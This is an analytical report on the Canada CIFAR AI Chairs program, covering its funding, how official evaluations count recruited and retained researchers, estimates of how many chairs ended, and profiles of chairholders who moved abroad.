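# Did the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs keep top researchers in Canada?

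## What the chairs offer and why Canada created them

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are renewable five-year research awards for professors who work on artificial intelligence at Canadian universities. The federal government has funded them since 2017, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organisation, runs the program. It is meant to bring leading researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Many of the best known, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton, still hold chairs, but others, including Marzyeh Ghassemi, Richard Zemel and Gillian Hadfield, have moved abroad. Nobody appears to have published the share of chairholders who stayed, so any answer has to rely on individual careers and on official counts that don't measure retention.

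The chairs are the largest research component of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the government announced in its March 2017 budget and renewed in 2021. The strategy also supports an AI institute in each of three cities: Toronto has the Vector Institute, Montreal has Mila and Edmonton has Amii. Each institute partners with nearby universities to do research, train students and work with companies. Every chairholder is affiliated with one of the three institutes.

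### The worry about losing professors

CIFAR began supporting AI research in 1983, when few companies had any use for it. Companies became interested once machine learning started to work well. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that the University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022) reports that Foteini Agrafioti, the head of Royal Bank of Canada's AI lab, remembered what followed as an "exodus" of students and professors to American companies. University administrators and business executives lobbied the federal government for money, and the 2017 budget gave CIFAR $125 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars).

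CIFAR named its first 29 chairs in Montreal in December 2018. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, explained there to Mann (2018) why recruitment and retention mattered so much to its founders: "We were worried about losing that critical mass of research expertise in Canada" (*CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*). CIFAR (2018) wrote in its own release that the program was meant to "attract and retain" more than 50 leading researchers. Its president at the time, Alan Bernstein, spoke of retention as already achieved. He said in a statement in the McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* that the strategy had let Canada keep "those who laid the groundwork for AI". The awards were days old, so he can only have meant that the promise of money had helped.

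CIFAR's September 2018 description of the strategy, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, gives four goals: more outstanding researchers and skilled graduates, strong research centres in the three cities, leadership on the social effects of AI, and a national research community. CIFAR mentions keeping people under the expected results, where it hoped to attract and retain talent "in Canadian universities and industry". By that standard, a professor who gives up teaching for a company lab counts as a success if the lab is in Montreal but not if it is in California.

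Those who lobbied for the strategy relied more on recollections than on counts to describe Canada's loss of researchers. The nearest thing to a baseline came from Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio had helped to found, which released its second survey of the world's AI talent in April 2019 (Element AI, 2019). BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reports that Canada had an outflow of 45 per cent and an inflow of 33 per cent. The United States had an outflow of 18 per cent and an inflow of 21 per cent.

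These percentages cover a much wider group than the professors the chairs target. Element AI looked at about 22,400 people worldwide who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, and at where researchers went to work after the PhD. It also counted some 36,500 self-described AI specialists online, but that count measures the workforce and seems not to have been used in the migration figures. All 21 conferences were held in English, and the method missed researchers who did not publish at them, including many in private labs, as VentureBeat's *Element AI CEO* (2019) noted.

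So the 45 per cent is roughly the share of published researchers who trained in Canada and then worked somewhere else. It would include a French student who took a doctorate in Montreal and went home, but not a Toronto professor with an American doctorate who left for Google. Subtracting 33 from 45 does not give a reliable figure for Canada's net loss, because BetaKit does not specify what each percentage is a share of. Galang (2019), in *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*, took the figures to mean that Canada had trouble retaining talent. That is fair, but the trouble was in retaining new PhDs, and an award for professors affects them only indirectly. The figures are still useful as a baseline because they describe 2018, before the chairs could have changed much.

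### From nomination to renewal

An institute has to nominate a professor for a chair; professors cannot apply themselves. Under the 2018 rules, a university that wanted to propose a candidate had to approach the right institute through its vice-president for research. Candidates had to be leaders in their field or, if early in their careers, show the potential to become leaders, and their work had to fit the institute's research priorities. Control over nominations gives the institutes a good deal of power over which researchers Canada tries to keep.

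CIFAR then approves or rejects the nominee. For the first cohort, an international committee reviewed the awards and advised CIFAR. Its members came from universities such as Stanford and Princeton and from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Some of these companies were hiring Canada's AI researchers, whom the chairs were meant to keep in the country.

A chair lasts five years, and the professor remains employed by the university while holding it. CIFAR and the institute can renew the chair for another five years. They did this for seven Vector Institute chairs in April 2023, the first renewals of the strategy's second phase, according to *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (Hemmadi, 2023). *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 42 awards, 20 of them to people who already held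 a chair, including Sutton. That round brought the total to 143 chairs.

### The money

The government set aside $86.5 million (69 per cent) of the first $125 million for the chairs, according to the federal industry department's evaluation of CIFAR (ISED, 2022). The rest supported the institutes, training and events, and work on AI's effects on society.

For the second phase, from 2021 to 2031, the government budgeted $443.8 million. Most of the increase went to purposes other than professors, such as commercialization, computing power and technical standards. The academic talent program was allotted $162.2 million, which covers research, training and collaboration at the institutes as well as chairs, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). This sum is therefore better compared with the whole first-phase budget of $125 million than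 with the $86.5 million earlier budgeted for chairs. The first phase was budgeted at $25 million a year for five years, and the new sum is about $16 million a year for ten. The actual drop was smaller, because CIFAR had drawn only about $16.5 million a year from the first phase by 2021.

The average award has shrunk, though. The first 29 chairs shared $30 million, or a little over $1 million each, which is about $207,000 a year. The 42 awards of May 2026 shared $24 million, or about $114,000 a year each. Neither announcement gives individual amounts, which may differ widely. The average chair now offers a little over half as much a year as it did in 2018, before adjusting for inflation, which matters if money helps keep professors in Canada.

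Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that CIFAR committed the last of the $162.2 million in the May 2026 round. The new terms run to 2031, but Strome could say only that every current chair had funding until at least March 2027. CIFAR and the institutes had asked for an extension in 2025, and in June 2026 the government announced a plan to expand the program to nearly 200 chairs.

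CIFAR's agreements with the institutes allow chairholders to spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administration, and minor hardware and equipment. The ISED evaluators examined the accounts of one institute, which they did not name, for January 2019 to March 2021. Salaries and training for graduate students made up 42 per cent of the spending, salary supplements 40 per cent, and everything else the remaining 18 per cent.

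The evaluators thought this confirmed what they had heard in interviews, that much of the money supports students. It does, but almost as much went to the professors themselves. If the proportions were the same across the first cohort, the supplement would have averaged about $83,000 a year. This figure is rough because the other two institutes may have divided their money quite differently.

### How a chair might hold a researcher

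Pay is the most direct reason to stay. A supplement of that size is a large addition to a professor's salary but was never likely to match a technology company's offer. Strome acknowledged in 2026 that Silicon Valley firms were offering a lot of money, but argued that some of the field's top people still chose Canadian universities for the quality of life and the network of colleagues.

Secure funding for students may matter more to someone who wants to run a lab. Professors who depend on one grant after another worry about how to pay each new student, and a chair removes some of that worry for five years at a time. In an interview for *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR* (Brooks, 2025), Yaoliang Yu of the University of Waterloo called the money "essential in attracting and retaining the best students" and said it left the group freer to try risky projects. In CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada’s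 AI talent ecosystem* (2025), Rupam Mahmood of the University of Alberta cited a *Nature* paper that took four years as the kind of work that short-term funding cannot cover. But chairholders also have other sources of funding. In the 2022 evaluation's survey, 43 of 51 respondents from the program had money from Canada's federal granting councils.

Chairs also gain colleagues. Sutton estimated that the University of Alberta went from about 10 core AI faculty to 35 in the strategy's first five years. Chairs at the Vector Institute share an office and computing facilities there, and chairs from across the country meet once a year. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, came closest to saying that these benefits were decisive. Papernot told Brooks that without the benefits of Vector membership, Canada "would not have adequately supported my proposed long-term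 research agenda".

These chairholders all stayed in Canada, and they were speaking to the organisation that had just renewed their funding. Their comments are good evidence of how a chair helps a lab, but weaker evidence of whether they would have left without one. Chairholders who did leave might rank the same benefits differently.

The program's most contentious attraction is that it lets chairholders also work for companies. CIFAR promised from the start that chairs would be free to "interact with industry", and people the evaluators interviewed said joint positions with companies helped attract researchers to Canada and keep them there. A professor can take a company salary without leaving the university or the country. CIFAR lists company affiliations for many chairholders, including NVIDIA for Sanja Fidler, Anthropic for Roger Grosse and Cohere for Joelle Pineau.

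Some Canadian executives objected. When Pineau was both leading Facebook's research lab in Montreal and working at McGill University, Louis Têtu, the head of the Quebec software company Coveo, told Hemmadi that Canada had "some serious questions to ask itself". He complained that the public paid for the research and foreign firms took the profit. Cam Linke, who runs Amii, answered that such professors keep training students, most of whom join or start other companies nearby.

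Both can be right, because a joint post may keep a researcher in Canada while taking much of their time away from the university. Sutton told Hemmadi in late 2021 that he was working "majority time" for DeepMind, Google's sister company, at its Edmonton lab. DeepMind later closed the lab, but Sutton and two other Alberta professors who had led it, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, kept their university posts and had their chairs renewed in 2026.

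Three-quarters of the 52 chairholders who answered the evaluators' survey had considered working abroad. Of these, 22 had considered a similar position abroad and 17 had considered positions both abroad and in Canada. The evaluators counted this as evidence that the program was effective at attracting and retaining people. It does suggest that most chairholders saw alternatives abroad, but the survey went only to people who had taken a chair, so it cannot show how many others weighed the same choice and went elsewhere.

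### No public duty to stay

Neither CIFAR's public descriptions of the award nor the 2022 evaluation's account of the terms includes a requirement to stay in Canada for the full five years or to repay money after leaving early. Such conditions could exist in the agreements between CIFAR and the institutes, or in a professor's contract with a university. As far as the published terms go, a chairholder who takes a job at an American university loses any remaining support but does not have to repay what they have already received.

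The Canada Research Chairs, a separate and older federal program, has stricter published rules. Its holders must work full time at the host university, and the university must notify the program's secretariat if a holder leaves before the award expires. These rules do not tie anyone to Canada either, but they mean a federal office learns of each early departure. CIFAR seems to have published no comparable rule for the AI chairs.

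## What the official recruitment and retention figures count

The federal industry department, ISED, has evaluated the chairs program twice. Only its first evaluation, from May 2022, divided the chairs into people recruited and people retained. ISED took these numbers from program data for fiscal years, which end on 31 March:

| Fiscal year | Recruited | Retained | Total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
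| 2018–19 | 20 | 23 | 43 | 46 |
| 2019–20 | 44 | 36 | 80 | 80 |
| 2020–21 | 55 | 50 | 105 | 85 |

Each row is a running total, so most of the 80 chairs in the second row are also among the 105 in the third. The targets are for the number of chairs, and ISED reported no target for how many chairholders should still be in Canada after a given time.

### Labels from the day of appointment

"Retained" describes people who were already in Canada when they became chairs, rather than people who later stayed. A Toronto professor who took a chair in 2018 was immediately counted as retained. If that professor later moved to New York and gave up the chair, the count would fall by one, then recover when CIFAR next appointed someone already in Canada. The count would therefore be the same if nobody had left or if ten people had left and CIFAR had replaced them with others already in Canada.

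CIFAR's announcements support this reading. According to IT World Canada's *CIFAR names first cohort of Artificial Intelligence Chairs*, 14 of the first 29 chairs were recruited and 15 retained. Davidson (2019), in *Canada’s top international AI talent grows to 80*, listed 34 more with a label beside each name, 21 "Recruited" and 13 "Retained". Subtracting both groups from ISED's 2019–20 row leaves 9 recruited and 8 retained, and their total of 17 matches the number of chairs that Galang reported CIFAR had added in April 2019. So the row seems to count everyone CIFAR had named by the label each person received at the start.

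The recruited column can also include people who were already in Canada. CIFAR applied the label to people who were "taking up their first faculty position in Canada and/or have been recruited" from abroad. That covers a student who finishes a doctorate in Montreal and becomes a professor at another university in the city. Keeping that student may be just as valuable as recruiting from abroad, since many new PhDs leave, but most people would call it retention. CIFAR did not say how many of the 21 had moved to Canada from another country. The 55 recruited chairs of 2021 are therefore best read as an upper limit on the number who came from abroad.

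On the day it announced their awards, CIFAR wrote that the other 13 "have chosen to remain in Canada". It did not say whether any of them had an offer from elsewhere.

Some of the publicity didn't distinguish between recruited and retained researchers. *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100* (Davidson, 2021) said Canada was welcoming "29 international researchers", and quoted the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, as saying the country had now "attracted more than 100" top researchers. One of the 29 was Richard Sutton, who had been leading DeepMind's lab in Edmonton since 2017. Ten weeks later, almost half of all chairs were in the retention category in ISED's data.

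ISED's second evaluation, dated January 2025, has no such split. It gives only totals, which rose from 113 chairs in 2021–22 to 121 and then 129 in the next two years, against a target of 135 by March 2026. ISED took the increase as evidence that the program had helped attract and retain researchers, but a rising total shows only that more people joined the program than left it.

### Asking chairholders whether they had looked abroad

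Both evaluations also relied on surveys. For the first, ISED ran an online survey of people across CIFAR's programs and received 219 responses, a 30 per cent response rate. Of these, 52 came from chairholders. ISED did not give a separate response rate for chairholders, but 52 is about half the number of chairs active in March 2021.

Three-quarters of the 52 respondents had considered a post abroad. Another five had considered a similar post within Canada, and eight had considered only the chair. In a separate question, 38 of the 52 agreed or strongly agreed that the strategy helps to retain "highly qualified personnel" in AI. That term covers skilled people in general, including those the institutes train, so the answers are opinions about the whole field, not the respondents' own reasons for staying.

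In the survey for the second evaluation, 72 of 120 chairholders (60 per cent) responded. Of these, 61 per cent had considered a post abroad, with 40 per cent considering posts only abroad and 21 per cent considering posts in Canada too. The figure in the first survey was 75 per cent. However, the published answers to the second survey's question add up to only 90 per cent. If the other 10 per cent skipped the question, the share among those who answered was about 68 per cent, and the drop is small. In the same survey, 84 per cent of chairholders thought the strategy "extremely important".

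The answers about foreign posts are weak evidence that the chairs kept people in Canada. Having "considered" a post could mean anything from reading a job advertisement to turning down a formal offer. Academics good enough for a chair usually look at jobs in several countries, whether or not Canada offers extra money. Those who chose Canada may have done so because of their family, their colleagues or the university's own offer.

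The question also combines recruitment and retention. It covers both someone in Boston who considered other American jobs before moving to Toronto and someone in Toronto who considered Boston but stayed. ISED did not report the two groups' answers separately, nor did it survey similar professors without chairs, who may have considered jobs abroad just as often.

It would have been more useful to ask chairholders whether they would have left Canada, or never come, without the award. Their answers would be hypothetical but would bear directly on retention. ISED asked a similar question about research, and 42 per cent of respondents to its second survey said their research would not have occurred without CIFAR's money. ISED reported no equivalent answer about where they would have lived.

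It is also unclear whether ISED surveyed anyone who had given up a chair. When ISED described the first survey, it mentioned "past and present participants" in CIFAR's other research programs but did not say whether former chairs were included. The number of people in the second survey, 120, is close to the number of active chairs at the time, which suggests that it went mainly or only to current holders. People such as Richard Zemel and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had moved to the United States, could have told the evaluators what might have kept them in Canada.

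The evaluators warned in 2022 that many of the people they interviewed ran the program or benefited from it, so their responses "may have been positively biased". They promised confidentiality and compared what different groups told them, but the comparison can't have helped much because most of the groups had a stake in the program. The 31 interviews were with people from CIFAR and its advisory bodies, the institutes, universities, ISED and other parts of government. The evaluation's strongest claim about cause, that the influx of researchers "would not have happened" without the strategy, also comes from these interviews.

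The warning about interviews also applies to the surveys, since many respondents would soon want their chairs renewed. ISED did not list bias among the limitations of its second evaluation. Of that evaluation's 38 interviews, 15 were with chairholders or members of CIFAR's international advisory committee, and 14 were with executives and board members of organisations that the strategy funds. Both evaluations did acknowledge that the strategy's effect is hard to separate from that of other programs.

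### Estimating how many chairs have ended

CIFAR announces new chairs but does not seem to announce when a chair ends. Comparing the names it has announced with the number of chairs active later gives a rough number of exits. An exit here means that a chair ended for any reason, so the person may not have left Canada.

CIFAR named 29 chairs in December 2018, 17 in April 2019, 34 in December 2019 and 29 in January 2021. That makes 109, but ISED counted 105 active chairs on 31 March 2021. The difference suggests that four chairs had left. Even the first cohort's five-year terms could not have run out by then, so anyone who had left must have resigned, retired, died or moved.

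Late starts could also explain some of the gap, as they probably did in 2019. By early April of that year, CIFAR had named 46 chairs, but ISED counted 43 for the fiscal year that had just ended. If the April cohort had 9 recruited and 8 retained chairs, as calculated above, the first two cohorts had 23 of each. ISED counted all 23 retained chairs but only 20 recruited ones, probably because three recruits had not arrived yet.

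This explanation works less well for 2021. Davidson reported that 57 researchers had taken up their first faculty position in Canada as chairs. If these are the chairs counted as recruited, the other 52 of the 109 were retained. ISED reported 55 recruited and 50 retained, two fewer in each category. The two missing recruits may not have arrived yet, but the two missing retained chairs already worked in Canada. It therefore seems likely that two chairs left early, and possible that four did.

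The December 2019 announcement lists 34 names, which matches its stated total. The January 2021 total of 29 can't be checked in the same way, because CIFAR's online list for that cohort has 23 names.

A second estimate covers the period after the total stopped rising. CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25 gives 126 active chairs, and paNOW reports that CIFAR and the institutes used the same number when they asked the government for more money. That was three fewer than in 2023–24, so at least three chairs had ended, plus one more for every new appointment during the year. By May 2026 the total was 143, according to Davidson. CIFAR made these announcements in between:

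| Announcement | New chairs | Renewed chairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 3 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| October 2025 | 2 | 10 |
| December 2025 | 5 | 6 |
| May 2026 | 22 | 20 |

The last four rounds added 31 people, which would have raised the number of chairs from 126 to 157 if nobody had left. The actual total was 143, which implies 14 exits. CIFAR did not give an exact date for the count of 126, so it may not include the three new chairs of April 2025. In that case, there were 17 exits. The numbers come from the lists of names in CIFAR's April announcement, Brooks's July article, *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025), *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) and Davidson's article of May 2026.

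That is 11 to 13 per cent of the chairs in a little over a year, far more than the four or fewer exits among the first 109. But many five-year terms ended in 2025 and 2026, so chairs could now lapse without anyone resigning. Some holders will have retired or joined a company in Toronto or Montreal, and an institute may have declined to renew others.

The estimate could be off by several people in either direction. Any chair that CIFAR appointed without an announcement would add an exit. Davidson listed two of the 22 newcomers, Tim Rudner and Ohad Shamir, as "nominations", and if the figure of 143 excludes them, there were two fewer exits. The estimate also depends on start dates, because CIFAR may have counted some people before or after it announced them.

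Without the 22 newcomers from a single round, the program would have had 121 chairs in May 2026, five fewer than in 2024–25. Unless many of those newcomers had started before CIFAR announced them, the program missed ISED's target of having 135 chairs by the end of March.

### Following the cohorts to renewal

Renewals are better evidence that people stayed, because a chairholder must have a post at a Canadian university. At least 19 of the 29 people CIFAR named in January 2021, or about two-thirds, appear among the renewals in the table, including Sutton, David Rolnick at McGill and Rahul Krishnan at the University of Toronto. They therefore still had a Canadian university post roughly five years later.

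The share of the cohort still working in Canada is probably higher than two-thirds. Ten members are not among these renewals, including four who are on CIFAR's list of 23 and six who are not. Some of the ten may have had their chairs renewed at another time, and others may work in Canada without a chair. But a renewed chairholder can spend much of the week working for a company, so the two-thirds are not all full-time professors.

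The same check shows that at least 16 of the 34 chairs from December 2019 were renewed. This minimum is much looser, because their terms began to run out in late 2024 and CIFAR may have renewed some of them before April 2025. CIFAR published whether each chair in this cohort was recruited or retained. The renewals found include nine of the 21 recruited chairs and seven of the 13 retained ones. The groups are too small, and the renewal lists too incomplete, to show that people already in Canada were more likely to stay.

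### No published stay rate

Accenture and CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (2020) is the document most likely to contain a proper stay rate. Accenture is a consulting firm, and CIFAR runs the strategy the report assesses. They used public sources and CIFAR's internal data to assess more than 50 indicators, and called the result an "initial discovery exercise". One of their questions was how the flow of AI talent into and out of Canada had changed.

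They answered it with a ranking based on LinkedIn profiles. Between 2015 and 2019, Canada rose 20 places to fourth of 55 countries in net migration of people with AI skills. The ranking is very weak evidence of whether professors stayed, because it covers anyone on LinkedIn who lists such skills and most of the period came before CIFAR named its first chairs.

Accenture and CIFAR wrote that the chairs program had "retained and recruited 80 world-class researchers", which is the number of chairs CIFAR had named by December 2019. Accenture's *Key Impacts of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, an infographic based on the report, changed this to "80%" of the world's leading researchers "retained and recruited to Canada". The percentage sign is evidently a mistake, and the figure should not be quoted as a retention rate.

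CIFAR's 2024–25 impact report and the two federal evaluations do not give the share of chairholders who stayed in Canada. The impact report counts active chairs and the awards they won, but does not report how many earlier chairholders had left the program or where they went.

Calculating a retention rate would require a list of everyone who has ever held a chair, including those who gave it up early. For each person, the list would need the dates the chair began and ended, why it ended, and the person's main employer and country at fixed points afterwards, such as three, five and eight years. It would also have to note who kept a Canadian title while working mainly elsewhere. It should record where each person worked before the appointment, so that people who came from abroad can be told apart from new Canadian PhDs.

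CIFAR and the institutes must already have the dates, since they pay for the chairs, and could find most of the later employers on university and company websites. To judge whether the chairs made a difference, they would also need to track comparable professors in Canada who never held one. If 85 per cent of both groups stayed for five years, the chairs would have funded research and training but not necessarily improved retention.

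## Chairholders who left Canada, wholly or in part

At least six people who held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair later took a main job outside Canada. For three of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Richard Zemel and Gillian Hadfield, university pages and the researchers' own statements give a fairly full account of the move. Departures usually become public when a foreign employer announces a new hire or a researcher updates an online biography.

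### Marzyeh Ghassemi

Ghassemi, who applies machine learning to health care, came to Toronto in the summer of 2018 after a doctorate at MIT. She was the University of Toronto's first joint hire in computational medicine, a partnership between computer science and medicine, according to the university's *MIT Technology Review's 2018 Innovators Under 35 List* (2018). CIFAR included her in its first group of chairs that December. She also received a Canada Research Chair in 2019, according to CIFAR's *Marzyeh Ghassemi*.

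At the launch of the chairs, Ghassemi told Mann that social and political factors had been important in her decision to come to Canada. "I do think the political climate in which you conduct your research affects you," she said. She pointed to the country's inclusive health system and said she told prospective doctoral students from abroad about its stricter gun controls. Mann reported no reasons related to the chair.

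She returned to MIT as an assistant professor in July 2021, about two years and seven months after CIFAR named her a chair. MIT's *School of Engineering welcomes new faculty* lists her new posts in medical engineering and computer science but gives no reason for the move.

It is hard to tell when Marzyeh Ghassemi's Canadian posts ended. The MIT Jameel Clinic's *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, a profile from her years as an assistant professor at MIT, lists her as on leave, presumably from Toronto. MIT's staff profile of the same title, still online in 2026, lists a Vector Institute post, a CIFAR chair and a Canada Research Chair. It is almost certainly out of date, because CIFAR no longer listed her in 2025 and a Canada Research Chair has to work full time at the Canadian host university. Her lab's own site, MIT CSAIL's *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, lists only MIT affiliations as current.

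CIFAR seems to have published which individual chairs were recruited or retained only for the December 2019 group, so Ghassemi's official category is uncertain. She came to her first faculty post in Canada from an American university, which fits CIFAR's definition of a recruited chair.

### Richard Zemel and Toniann Pitassi

Zemel had spent most of his career in Toronto. He earned his doctorate there in 1994, taught at the University of Arizona, and returned in 2000. He helped found the Vector Institute and became its first research director in 2017. He still held that position when CIFAR named him a chair in January 2021, as the University of Toronto's *Four U of T computer science researchers named CIFAR AI Chairs* shows.

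By that autumn Zemel was teaching a course on neural networks at Columbia University in New York. He therefore spent less than a year of a five-year award in Canada. He had been a Toronto professor for two decades, so under CIFAR's definitions he belongs in the retention category.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's *Dr. Richard Zemel*, a tribute that accompanied his lifetime achievement award in 2023, described his move to Columbia two years earlier as a leave from Toronto. It credited him with supervising 19 PhD graduates and 8 postdoctoral researchers, many of whom took jobs in Canada or the United States. Columbia Engineering's *Richard Zemel* now lists him as holding a named professorship and lists his Toronto and Vector positions as past ones. Neither organisation gives a reason for the move.

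Columbia University's *CS Welcomes Three New Faculty* announced the hiring of two Toronto professors, Zemel and Toniann Pitassi. Pitassi works on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Columbia listed a CIFAR research chair among her previous positions, but in 2025, about four years after she joined Columbia, CIFAR still listed her as a Toronto professor and chair "on leave".

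### Gillian Hadfield

Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar who studies how to govern AI. She is from Toronto and taught law there from 1995 to 2000, then spent 17 years at the University of Southern California. She told Patel (2025, *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*) that she moved back in 2018 because she was starting to work on AI. She had a chance to join the Vector Institute and work more with computer scientists.

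Because the wider federal strategy funds the Vector Institute, this is good evidence that the strategy helped bring someone to Canada. It is not evidence that the chair did, since the chair came four years later. CIFAR named Hadfield in October 2022 in a group of eight (Sandusky 2022, *CIFAR, Amii and the Vector Institute name eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). She was the first social scientist at Vector to hold a chair, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director Gillian Hadfield named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. Hadfield had been the first director of that institute, a University of Toronto centre for research on technology and society.

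In June 2024, Hadfield (2024) announced that she would join Johns Hopkins University on 1 July, calling the job an "amazing opportunity to amplify my work on AI policy and alignment". The university offered two things that a research award can't. She told Patel that it was starting a school of government and policy in Washington, and that she would also have a part-time post in computer science, her first in that field.

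Hadfield's formal ties to Canada loosened gradually. The University of Toronto's *Prof. Gillian Hadfield* lists her as on leave for 2024–25 and dates her chair from 2022 to 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds her work, still mentions both the leave and the chair in its profile, *Gillian Hadfield*. By November 2026, Hadfield's own *Bio* described her as a "status-only" professor of law at Toronto, a title for people whose main employer is elsewhere. The Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield* still lists her as a faculty member. Neither of these two recent biographies mentions a CIFAR chair.

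Hadfield's official category is not public either. She would probably have counted as retained under CIFAR's earlier wording, because she had been back in Toronto for four years and had held her first Canadian faculty post in the 1990s.

Ghassemi and Hadfield both came to Canada from the United States and later went back. Counting only arrivals or only departures would misrepresent their cases, so time spent in the country is a fairer measure. Ghassemi worked in Toronto for about three years and Hadfield, on her second stay, for about six. Canada benefited from their teaching and research, but neither stayed for the full term of her chair.

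### The moves to xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT

When the three institutes and CIFAR asked for more money in July 2025, they cited professors who had left Canadian universities for ETH Zurich, MIT and Elon Musk's company xAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, reported the destinations but not the professors' names. Chairholders had moved to all three, but the institutes may have meant other people, including professors who never held a chair.

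Jimmy Ba is the chairholder who moved to xAI. He studied under Geoffrey Hinton and became an assistant professor at Toronto, and CIFAR made him a chair in 2018. CIFAR's *Jimmy Ba* lists him as "on leave". He was one of xAI's twelve founders in 2023 and left the company in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). CIFAR did not list him as a chair that July, so he had not rejoined the program by then. Of the six, Ba comes closest to the loss the strategy's founders feared, in which an American technology company hires away a researcher trained in Canada.

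Juan Carrasquilla, a physicist who uses machine learning to study quantum systems, appears to have moved from Toronto to Zurich. A University of Toronto profile describes him as a Vector Institute research scientist and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. In September 2023, when he was an assistant professor at Toronto, the board that oversees Switzerland's federal universities appointed him associate professor at ETH Zurich (ETH Board, *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, 2023). Two years later he was hiring for his own laboratory there (ETH Zurich, *Postdoctoral position automated scientific discovery, computational quantum many-body physics, and machine learning*, 2025).

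Ghassemi is the only one of the six who went to MIT. She moved four years before the institutes wrote their proposal, so this match is the least certain.

| Researcher | Chair | Move | New main post | Later tie to Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marzyeh Ghassemi | 2018 | July 2021 | MIT | Leave, apparently from Toronto |
| Richard Zemel | January 2021 | Autumn 2021 | Columbia University | Leave from Toronto |
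| Toniann Pitassi | By 2021 | Autumn 2021 | Columbia University | Chair "on leave" in 2025 |
| Jimmy Ba | 2018 | 2023 | xAI, until February 2026 | Chair "on leave" |
| Juan Carrasquilla | By 2023 | Appointed September 2023 | ETH Zurich | None found |
| Gillian Hadfield | October 2022 | July 2024 | Johns Hopkins University | Toronto title and Vector post |

This list is incomplete because it includes only people whose chair and move are both on record, so the true number could be much higher.

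Jakob Foerster is a borderline case. According to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*, he received a CIFAR chair in 2019, worked at Facebook's AI lab in California and joined Oxford in the autumn of 2021. Oxford's account mentions no Canadian job in between. He may have accepted the award and never taken it up, in which case Canada failed to recruit him but did not lose him. He could then be one of the two recruited chairs who seem to be missing from ISED's count of March 2021. The six people in the table can't explain that gap, because they all moved after the count.

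All six worked at the University of Toronto or the Vector Institute. That is a lot for one university, which counted 23 chairholders in October 2022. But three of the six had already moved by then, and the university did not say whether it still counted them. Toronto may lose more chairholders because it has so many, or its departures may be easier to find because the people are well known.

Five of the six went to other universities, though the strategy's founders had worried most about losing researchers to technology companies. The imbalance may not be real, because universities publish the names and start dates of new professors, while a company can hire a researcher without announcing it. A professor who joined a company while keeping the university job would also not appear in the table.

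### Comparing CIFAR's lists

CIFAR publishes a list of its current chairs. Comparing a 2025 copy with one from July 2026 gives a rough check on who has left, though only for names alphabetically as far as Elina Robeva of the University of British Columbia. The 2025 copy had 94 names in that range. By July 2026, 83 of them were still on the list, 11 were not, and CIFAR had added 17 others.

The loss of 11 from 94 is about 12 per cent, within the 11 to 13 per cent that CIFAR's announcements and totals imply for roughly the same period. Both estimates rely on CIFAR, so they are not fully independent, but they use different records.

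Only two of the 11 researchers removed from the list, Hadfield and Pitassi, have a documented move abroad, and both moved before the period. Hadfield had been at Johns Hopkins since 2024 and Pitassi at Columbia since 2021. Removal can therefore come years after a researcher has left, so a count of chairs that ended in 2025 and 2026 will include some older departures. Five of the other nine were with Amii, three with Mila and one with Vector, and their removal from the list is not evidence that they went abroad.

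The same comparison covers six of the eight members of the October 2022 group, because it includes only part of the alphabet. All but Hadfield of these six still held chairs in July 2026.

Being on leave does not reliably show whether a chairholder will stay. The 2025 list marks two people as "on leave", Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia and Pitassi. By July 2026, Pitassi had gone from the list, but Park was still on it and no longer marked as on leave. Counting everyone on leave as departed would have been wrong about Park, and counting them all as retained would have been wrong about Pitassi for years.

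The lists can also omit a move. In 2025 CIFAR gave Hadfield's affiliations as Toronto, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and Vector, and did not mention a leave or Johns Hopkins.

### Professors who stay and also work for companies

Some chairholders keep their Canadian professorship but move much of their work to a company. Of the first 100 people on the July 2026 list, 13 have a company affiliation. They include two University of Toronto professors, Chris Maddison, who is affiliated with DeepMind, and Colin Raffel, who is affiliated with the AI company Hugging Face.

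Thirteen is only a rough figure. CIFAR still lists Michael Bowling with DeepMind, which has closed the Edmonton lab he helped to lead. CIFAR also does not give the hours that each person works for a company, or where they do that work, so readers cannot tell an advisory role of a few days a month from a job that takes up most of the week.

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia is the most difficult recent case. His earlier career in the United States included a professorship at the University of Wyoming and research jobs at Uber and OpenAI. CIFAR made him a chair in October 2022, in the same group as Hadfield. He has been a senior adviser to DeepMind, according to *Jeff Clune*, a profile by LawZero, an AI safety non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded.

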